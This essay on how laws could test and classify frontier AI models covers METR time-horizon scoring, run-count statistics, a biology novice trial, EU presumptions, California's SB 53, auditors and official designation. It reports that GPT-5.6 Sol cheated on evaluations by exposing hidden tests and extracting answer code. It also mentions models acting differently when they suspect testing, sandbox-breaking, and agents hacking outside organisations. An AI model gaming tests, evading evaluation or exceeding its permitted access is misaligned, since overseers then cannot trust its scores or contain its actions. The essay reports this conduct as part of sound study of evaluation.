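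Someone also has to choose which version of a model to test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has filters that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. A tester who used Fable might find that it cannot do things Mythos does easily. A statute can specify which version to test. If lawmakers worry that someone will steal the weights or get around the filters, they should choose the version without filters.

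Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and according to Anthropic, its newest models suspect this more often than its other recent ones.

### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that tests models for several developers, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it. It runs a model on many tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model would succeed half the time, called the 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

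METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model's trial submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

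| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

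If a law covered every model with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method but would under the other two. A regulator could end this argument by adopting the usual method, but the best method depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. If the law is about AI that automates research, it makes sense to count a stolen answer to a programming task as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the programming. If the law is about hacking, the theft is evidence of the skill that worries legislators. Testers also have to detect the cheating, and METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

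METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in model capabilities. That seems a reasonable judgement, but another evaluator could have trusted the trend less, and the measurement would not have resolved the disagreement.

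### How much ten runs can show

After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a checkpoint saved later in the model's development. This newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled from the earlier version's three in ten. The exact 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well, is 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten and 26 to 88 per cent for six. If both versions really succeeded 45 per cent of the time, a rate within both intervals, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

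The newer version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. A legal trigger based on a success rate would have to allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds in at least half of its runs, and the tester makes ten. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would meet the threshold by chance about 15 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60 per cent would fall short about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 runs, both errors fall below 2 per cent. This is ordinary measurement error, like that of the scales that weigh lorries, and a regulator can reduce it by paying for more runs. The regulator would also have to specify that the first set of runs counts, or a developer could repeat the test until its model fell below the threshold.

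Showing that a model can do something is far easier than showing that it can't. When Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack once, it proved that it was able to. If it had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 26 per cent, because a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time fails ten times in a row about once in 20 tries:

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

To rule out a success rate of 1 per cent or higher with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 300 runs with no successes, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Even a rate that low matters, because an attacker can keep trying.

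Three hundred runs of a computer task may be affordable. At 100 million tokens each, they would use 30 billion tokens and cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. But the runs would cover only the set-up that the testers used. A model that fails 300 times with clumsy prompts might still succeed with good ones, and AISI found that a later checkpoint of the same model can change the estimate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind a finding and to treat it as expired when those assumptions no longer hold.

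### Novices in a laboratory

Testers can find out whether a model can hack a network by watching it try, but they can't run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so they have to use a substitute. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

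For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

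The trial was too small, given how rarely participants succeeded, to prove that the models did not help, though a developer's expert could cite it as proof. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

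An enforcer's expert could point to other results from the same trial. In the cell-growing task, one of five, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. They also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 per cent chance that it helped at all. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval ranges from a modest fall in the success rate to more than a doubling.

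If a law applied to models that double a novice's success rate, this trial would not show whether the law covered the 2025 models. The trial would be even less useful if the law used the phrase "meaningful help", because Hong and colleagues note that specialists have no agreed definition of meaningful help to a novice.

The trial also makes it harder to infer danger from a written test. Models had done very well on benchmarks of virology and laboratory planning, yet the novices who used them seldom finished their tasks. Specialists write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. About 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

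These facts support two opposite forecasts. One specialist may conclude that hands-on skill is the main obstacle and that models will do little to help people overcome it. Another may reply that the participants had only four hours of training with AI, that a determined attacker would get far more out of the same models, and that models have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. A new trial would take months, and developers would have replaced the tested models by the time the results came out.

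Developers have had to decide without waiting for such evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, put the model at CB-1, the company's level for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reached the same result, partly because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

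For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams of specialists work on demanding scenarios with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided the model was still below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody had specified what number would have put it above the threshold.

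That complaint is fair, and a regulator could address it by setting a threshold, such as a feasibility score of six out of ten from most graders. The threshold would be arbitrary, but everyone would know when a model crossed it. Specialists would still disagree about whether a score of six meant that someone could build the weapon.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach this level. It can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

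OpenAI responded by tightening security around its most capable models, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. To make that decision, OpenAI did not have to establish that Astra could do these things, only conclude that the evidence did not rule it out.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two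 previously unknown flaws. Specialists then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found, and the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw is real. Few experts would dispute that Astra can break into some well-protected systems. Whether it can break into "many" is less clear, since OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. The announcement also leaves unclear how much the specialists who led the tests steered the model. Nobody had much reason to dispute these points, because OpenAI made the finding about its own model. If a government had made the same finding and OpenAI had objected, the company's lawyers would have argued about "many"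 and "without human intervention".

Two developers can reach different conclusions from similar scores. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 also comes close to a perfect score on ExploitBench, but Anthropic maintains that the model has not reached the company's higher cyber tier, which requires fully autonomous operations with new kinds of attack. The companies word their thresholds differently and each had other evidence, so neither is necessarily wrong. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the models differ or only the definitions do.

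A law could use "cannot rule out" as its trigger, so that officials could act early and would need to show only a gap in the evidence. This would suit small tests, which rarely rule out an ability, but for the same reason the trigger might cover nearly every leading model. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that Google's assessment of Gemini 4, released in the autumn, could not rule out various thresholds. If every large model qualifies, officials are in effect applying a compute threshold and paying for the tests as well. Experts would also disagree about how serious a doubt must be to count. To avoid that, legislators would have to state what evidence is enough to rule out an ability, for example 300 failures on a named set of tasks with a fixed budget and specified tools.

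### Twice as fast

A numerical threshold can leave plenty of room for disagreement if nobody can measure the quantity directly. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own AI research, and the company has tied this threshold to a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company had updated the threshold since its previous report. Publicly, the company stated that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, which it shared with METR, the company conceded that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed a factor of two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

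In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two organisations had seen largely the same evidence.

METR carried out this review as part of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used an index combining many benchmark scores, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies'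 models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

None of these figures quite measures what the threshold is about, because some of the faster progress may have causes other than AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. On that basis, a total factor of 1.9 becomes about 1.7 for AI alone (1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9), and a total of 2.8 becomes about 2.4. Employees who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR is wary of such surveys. In May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier research on how badly people judge such effects.

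Experts with access to Anthropic's internal data still disagreed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 came out a few days later with a factor of 1.88 and an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the company refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were two or higher. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected that a company with those numbers could not confidently claim to be below two. Read loosely, the results imply a 32 per cent chance that the factor was at least two. That would put the model below the threshold on a test of "more likely than not"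 but over it on a test of "cannot rule out". The dispute was largely about the standard of proof, which the framework could have specified.

The day after the release, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold after all. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares in the United States. The framework's test is whether the company will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. A court reviewing such a decision would have to assess a forecast about models that did not yet exist.

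### Findings that nobody disputes

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by using only findings that are hard to dispute. A law might cover any model that completes The Last Ones at least once in ten runs, with 100 million tokens per run and a named set of tools. Lawmakers would have set the task, the effort and the threshold, and a program would score the runs. Testers would not need an opinion about cybersecurity, though two of them would occasionally get different results by chance. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would trigger the rule about 97 per cent of the time.

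Chance adds very little uncertainty to scores on larger tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. The margin of error on that score is about 1.4 percentage points. If a law named this test and set the pass mark at 80 per cent, nobody could seriously dispute that the model had passed.

So a capability finding does not always need contested judgement. Diver described this kind of rule when he imagined tables for judging pilots, and it has similar drawbacks. It would probably work best for hacking, where the test can closely resemble the harm, but it would miss biological weapons almost entirely. For those, a law could instead name a written virology test, which officials could apply easily, but the trial with novices suggests that such a score is a weak guide to what people can do in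 a laboratory.

A public test also stops working as models improve. Its answers may leak into training data, which is why OpenAI built a replacement for ExploitBench. Even without leaks, every leading model eventually gets a perfect score. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use them to tell the best models apart. Smaller models will presumably follow, and a law that relied on such tasks would then cover more and more ordinary models without being amended, much as the Delaney Clause came to cover ever smaller traces of carcinogens. Choosing harder tasks would reopen the disagreement about which tasks represent the harm.

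A developer that knew the test could also train a model to refuse that particular simulated attack while leaving its general hacking skill intact. Regulators could keep the tasks secret, but then the developer could not check in advance whether the law would cover its model, or easily challenge how the testers scored it.

The rule would also apply later than a compute threshold, because a model must exist before it can demonstrate a success. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stricter controls when people inside the company were already working with it.

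Lawmakers could apply the law to any model that passes the fixed test, without exempting models that fail. Officials would then need no experts for the models that passed. They would still have to decide whether to cover a model that failed the simulated attack but found unknown flaws in a browser, or one whose danger only a biologist would recognize.

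## Presumptions, developers' own commitments and outside evaluators

Someone has to decide about borderline models like these, but it doesn't have to be a judge. Lawmakers can presume capability from a simple fact, hold a developer to its own published promises, require it to hire an outside evaluator, or let an official name the models the law covers. Courts still have a role under each arrangement, but they usually decide a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous.

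### The European presumption

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that courts draw from a simple fact until the affected party disproves it. For example, English courts presume that a person is dead if nobody has known them to be alive for seven years. The judge doesn't investigate what happened, and the missing person can rebut the presumption by showing that they are alive.

Article 51 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* attaches such a presumption to the 10^25 line, and the European Commission's *Article 52*, from its online edition of the Act, gives the procedure for a model above it:

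1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that the model will cross it.
2. With the notification, the developer may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk.
3. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class.

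The presumption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it determines who loses. Suppose the available tests indicate a 30 per cent chance that a model poses systemic risk. If the Commission had to show that the risk was more likely than not, it would fail. But if "sufficiently substantiated" means that the developer must show at least an 80 per cent chance that there is no such risk, the developer fails on the same evidence. The Act puts no percentage on the phrase, so the Commission has considerable freedom to decide how much proof to require, and the EU's courts would review that decision only for manifest error.

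Timing makes the presumption harder to rebut. Under Article 52, a developer should submit its arguments with its notification to the Commission, which may be due well before training ends. The developer may therefore have to argue about what a model can't do before the model is fully trained. If the Commission has individually designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 doesn't mention developers whose models entered the class by presumption and then turned out to be weak.

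The exception is also vague, much like Diver's exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots. Article 51 presumes a capability, but the test in Article 52 is whether the model poses a risk, and neither article sets a pass mark. The developer of a video generator trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might concede that its model is among the most advanced of its kind but argue that it couldn't help anyone attack a network. Experts would probably accept that argument, but they would disagree much more about whether a chatbot a year behind the leading models poses a risk.

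The leading companies have little reason to tell a regulator that their new flagship models fall short of the frontier. Companies behind the frontier are more likely to submit rebuttals, and there will be more such companies. Mondaq reports a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover more models. Because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, the developer of a model just over 10^25 will also have a better case for an exception each year. If 100 models crossed the threshold in a year and the developers of a fifth of them objected, the AI Office would have to settle 20 capability disputes. Legislators adopted the presumption partly to avoid such disputes.

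Below the threshold, it is the Commission that has to justify a designation. Besides the model's size, data and training compute, Annex XIII requires it to consider the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users. Officials can count several of these. Under a second presumption in the annex, a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Commission could therefore designate a popular model for its "impact" without closely assessing what it can do. But the number of customers doesn't show whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so designating a dangerous model with few customers would still require a judgement about capability.

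Outsiders can prompt a designation. The Act's scientific panel may send the Commission a formal alert about a model. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or rebuttal decision under these articles, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. It may have handled some rebuttals privately, since notifications contain trade secrets.

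The Commission has moved faster when it only has to count users. The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, after each declared enough users to reach that law's threshold. The Commission still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was, and classified it as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. That decision brought the chatbot under a different law and did not depend on what OpenAI's models can do.

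A presumption settles which models the AI Act covers, but not when the Act's duties begin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By October her officials were reviewing more than 30 companies' answers to information requests sent in August. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether Virkkunen is right, but it could do so by interpreting the Act rather than by making a technical judgement.

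### Holding developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 binds large developers to the frameworks they publish, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists breaches of the framework rules among the violations the state can fine. Ziosi and her co-authors explain that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, and leaves government bodies to verify their claims. A judge should then only have to compare what the company wrote with what it did.

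A watchdog group called the Midas Project tested this idea in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the model was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

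OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It cited the safety report it had published with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

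A judge could settle the first part of this dispute by reading the documents, without hearing from a computer scientist. If the wording is ambiguous, it isn't obvious which side should benefit, because a private document that a statute makes binding has something in common with both a contract and a penal law. American courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. They also tend to read penal laws narrowly, which would help it.

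If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would become a dispute about the model's capabilities after all. OpenAI based its view of the model's autonomy on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and it admits that it has no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But in court the state would have to prove that the model was autonomous enough, so a gap in the evidence would favour OpenAI.

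How easily a company's promise can be enforced therefore depends on its wording. If a company promises safeguards for any model that *has* long-range autonomy, the court has to decide whether the model has it. The court's task is far easier if the promise covers any model that the company's safety committee *finds* to have long-range autonomy, because it only has to check that the committee met and what it concluded. But a committee that always gives the convenient answer would satisfy that promise. The state would then have to rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and the company could defend itself by showing that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

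Nobody seems to have reported an outcome. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. But the caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It would take 400 violations at that rate to match the maximum penalty for one violation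 of SB 53.

That may matter less than it seems, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A company that repeats a misleading safety promise to millions of users could owe more under ordinary consumer law than under the statute written for AI.

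Enforcing either law requires evidence from inside the company. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges in the complaint that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to CBS News. How well the state can enforce a promise about internal tests depends on its access to the records of those tests.

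Developers can also rewrite their promises. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the Illinois law has a similar rule, according to the National Law Review. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

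The approach can also penalise caution. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 per cent on a virology test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" for models with biological skills. If both release a model that scores 65 per cent without safeguards, only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will advise it to write its next framework more like its rival's. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the three state laws, according to Mondaq. Such a document should leave less room for arguments about wording, but it may promise less.

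### Evaluators and who pays them

A third approach uses independent evaluators to test models or audit a developer's compliance. According to the National Law Review, Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety, have no financial conflict of interest, and judge whether the company substantially complies with the Act, which includes following its own framework. The company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Law firms differ on whether it must also publish a redacted copy of the full report.

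The auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous, unless the company's duties under its framework depend on that. For example, an auditor would notice if the company had promised 300 test runs and done only 40. A court wouldn't need to examine the model to fine a company for failing to hire an auditor. The National Law Review doesn't list an unfavourable audit as a violation, but one would give the attorney general good evidence that the company had broken its framework.

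The Illinois law requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted by Mondaq. Accountants have had such standards for financial statements for decades, but none exist yet for frontier AI, so two auditors could examine the same company in quite different ways. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make clear how much an audit proves. They place the best current practice at the first level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only a fourth-level audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out a third- or fourth-level audit.

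California has started by regulating the auditors. Another Mondaq article describes two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law will have to register from 2029, keep reports for ten years and avoid judging their own earlier work. An auditor also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for evaluators that convince a state agency of their expertise. Neither law requires a developer to be audited.

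SB 813 does give developers a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is weaker than a presumption, which would have treated a clean audit as proof of reasonable care unless the injured person disproved it. The auditor's opinion would then have decided many cases. Under SB 813, a jury can give the audit whatever weight it likes, so both sides will still bring their own experts.

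The main objection is that companies choose and pay the people who judge them. An evaluator that gives harsh verdicts may lose the next contract to a more lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

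People also move between the two sides. Besides Dean Ball, at least two contributors to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors have changed jobs since working on it. One has joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. These moves don't suggest that anyone behaved badly, but they do show how few people know the subject, and why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and a public body to inspect the auditors.

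In November, four experts appointed by Newsom recommended that California license evaluators, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and set state standards for safety and security. They also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies could no longer pick their evaluators. These are still proposals, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

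There is some evidence that assigning auditors works. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone else re-measure some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Those under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

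The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment alone achieved. It also concerned smoke, which a second inspector can measure. If an evaluator concludes that a model would not give real help to a novice, the state has no comparable measurement to check that conclusion. Assignment can remove an evaluator's reason to please the company, but two honest evaluators could still disagree, and a company's result would then depend partly on which one it was assigned.

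State standards could reduce that element of chance. If they fixed the tests and the pass mark, a court could check whether the evaluator had followed the instructions, and the officials who wrote the standards would make the contested judgement instead of each developer.

### Letting an official name the models

The last device has no published test. According to Mondaq, a 2026 executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" and let the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decide how much training compute brings a model within it.

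The director can consult classified evidence, cover a model that used only 8 × 10^25 operations, and change the line without waiting for Congress. A developer has little to challenge while the scheme is voluntary, because federal courts generally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences. If Congress attached duties to the director's choice, a court would probably defer heavily to the director on national security, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's supply chain case.

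American law on terrorist groups shows how far that deference can go. The secretary of state may designate a group as a foreign terrorist organisation after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism, and that its terrorism threatens American citizens or national security. When an Iranian opposition group challenged its designation, the federal appeals court in Washington checked in 1999 whether the record supported the first two findings. It refused to review the third because it thought judges had no means of deciding what threatens national security. If a statute let an official designate AI models that threaten national security, a court might likewise refuse to review the finding of a threat.

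The developer would still have some procedural rights. In 2014 the same court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. The judges did not question the president's view of the danger, but they held that Ralls should have had the chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A developer in that position could correct a mistake about its model, such as a test result that belonged to a different version, but it couldn't expect a court to decide between conflicting expert opinions.

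### Speed, consistency and openness to challenge

| | EU presumption | Developer's own framework | Outside evaluator | Naming by an official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the technical judgement | The legislature in advance, then the Commission if the developer objects | The developer | The evaluator, or whoever writes its standards | The official |
| What a court has to decide | Whether the Commission made a manifest error | What the framework promised and whether the company did it | Whether the company hired a qualified, independent evaluator, and how much weight the findings deserve | Whether the official had the power and followed a fair procedure |
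| Speed | Can apply before training ends | Depends on the company's own schedule | Yearly in Illinois | Can be immediate |
| Consistency | High above the line, lower for rebuttals and designations | Low between companies | Low without common standards | Depends on the officeholder |
| Who can challenge the result | The developer | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, by suing; the developer, by disputing the findings | The developer, on narrow grounds |

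Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations turns out to be capable of breaking into hardened computer systems. In Europe, the developer would have notified the Commission before training ended, and the model would be in the systemic-risk class unless the Commission had accepted a rebuttal. The US official could name the model the day he received the evidence. An auditor in Illinois might arrive 11 months later, after the company had replaced the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 within three months of each other, so a yearly audit would probably have to cover several generations. The company's own framework might never apply, because the model is below the compute threshold in the American state laws, although a company may promise more than the statute requires.

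The presumption treats two models with the same compute total alike, even if one is much weaker, and leaves it to the weaker model's developer to object. Developers' own frameworks closely fit each company's models and tests, but the same capability can trigger safeguards at one company and not at another. Officials can treat similar cases alike, but without published criteria outsiders can't tell whether they have, and their successors may judge differently.

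Companies have more ways to challenge these decisions than the public does. A developer that thinks the Commission has wrongly included its model can go to court. Members of the public might never learn that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, and if they wanted to challenge the decision, they would struggle to show that it affected them individually, as EU courts usually require. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework and publicise an apparent breach, but depended on the attorney general to act on it. Under the executive order, the public might not even know which models the director had named. An evaluator's published findings would at least give outsiders something to dispute, which is a good reason to require more than a summary.

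## Court cases about whether a model is dangerous

A developer will fight hardest against attempts to switch off its model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois give no official the power to do that. In the second half of 2026, an AI company, two members of Congress and a California state agency each proposed a way to create this power, and their proposals give judges very different roles. Meanwhile, several attorneys general and campaign groups asked courts to halt AI development under ordinary consumer and nuisance law.

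### Three designs for halting a model

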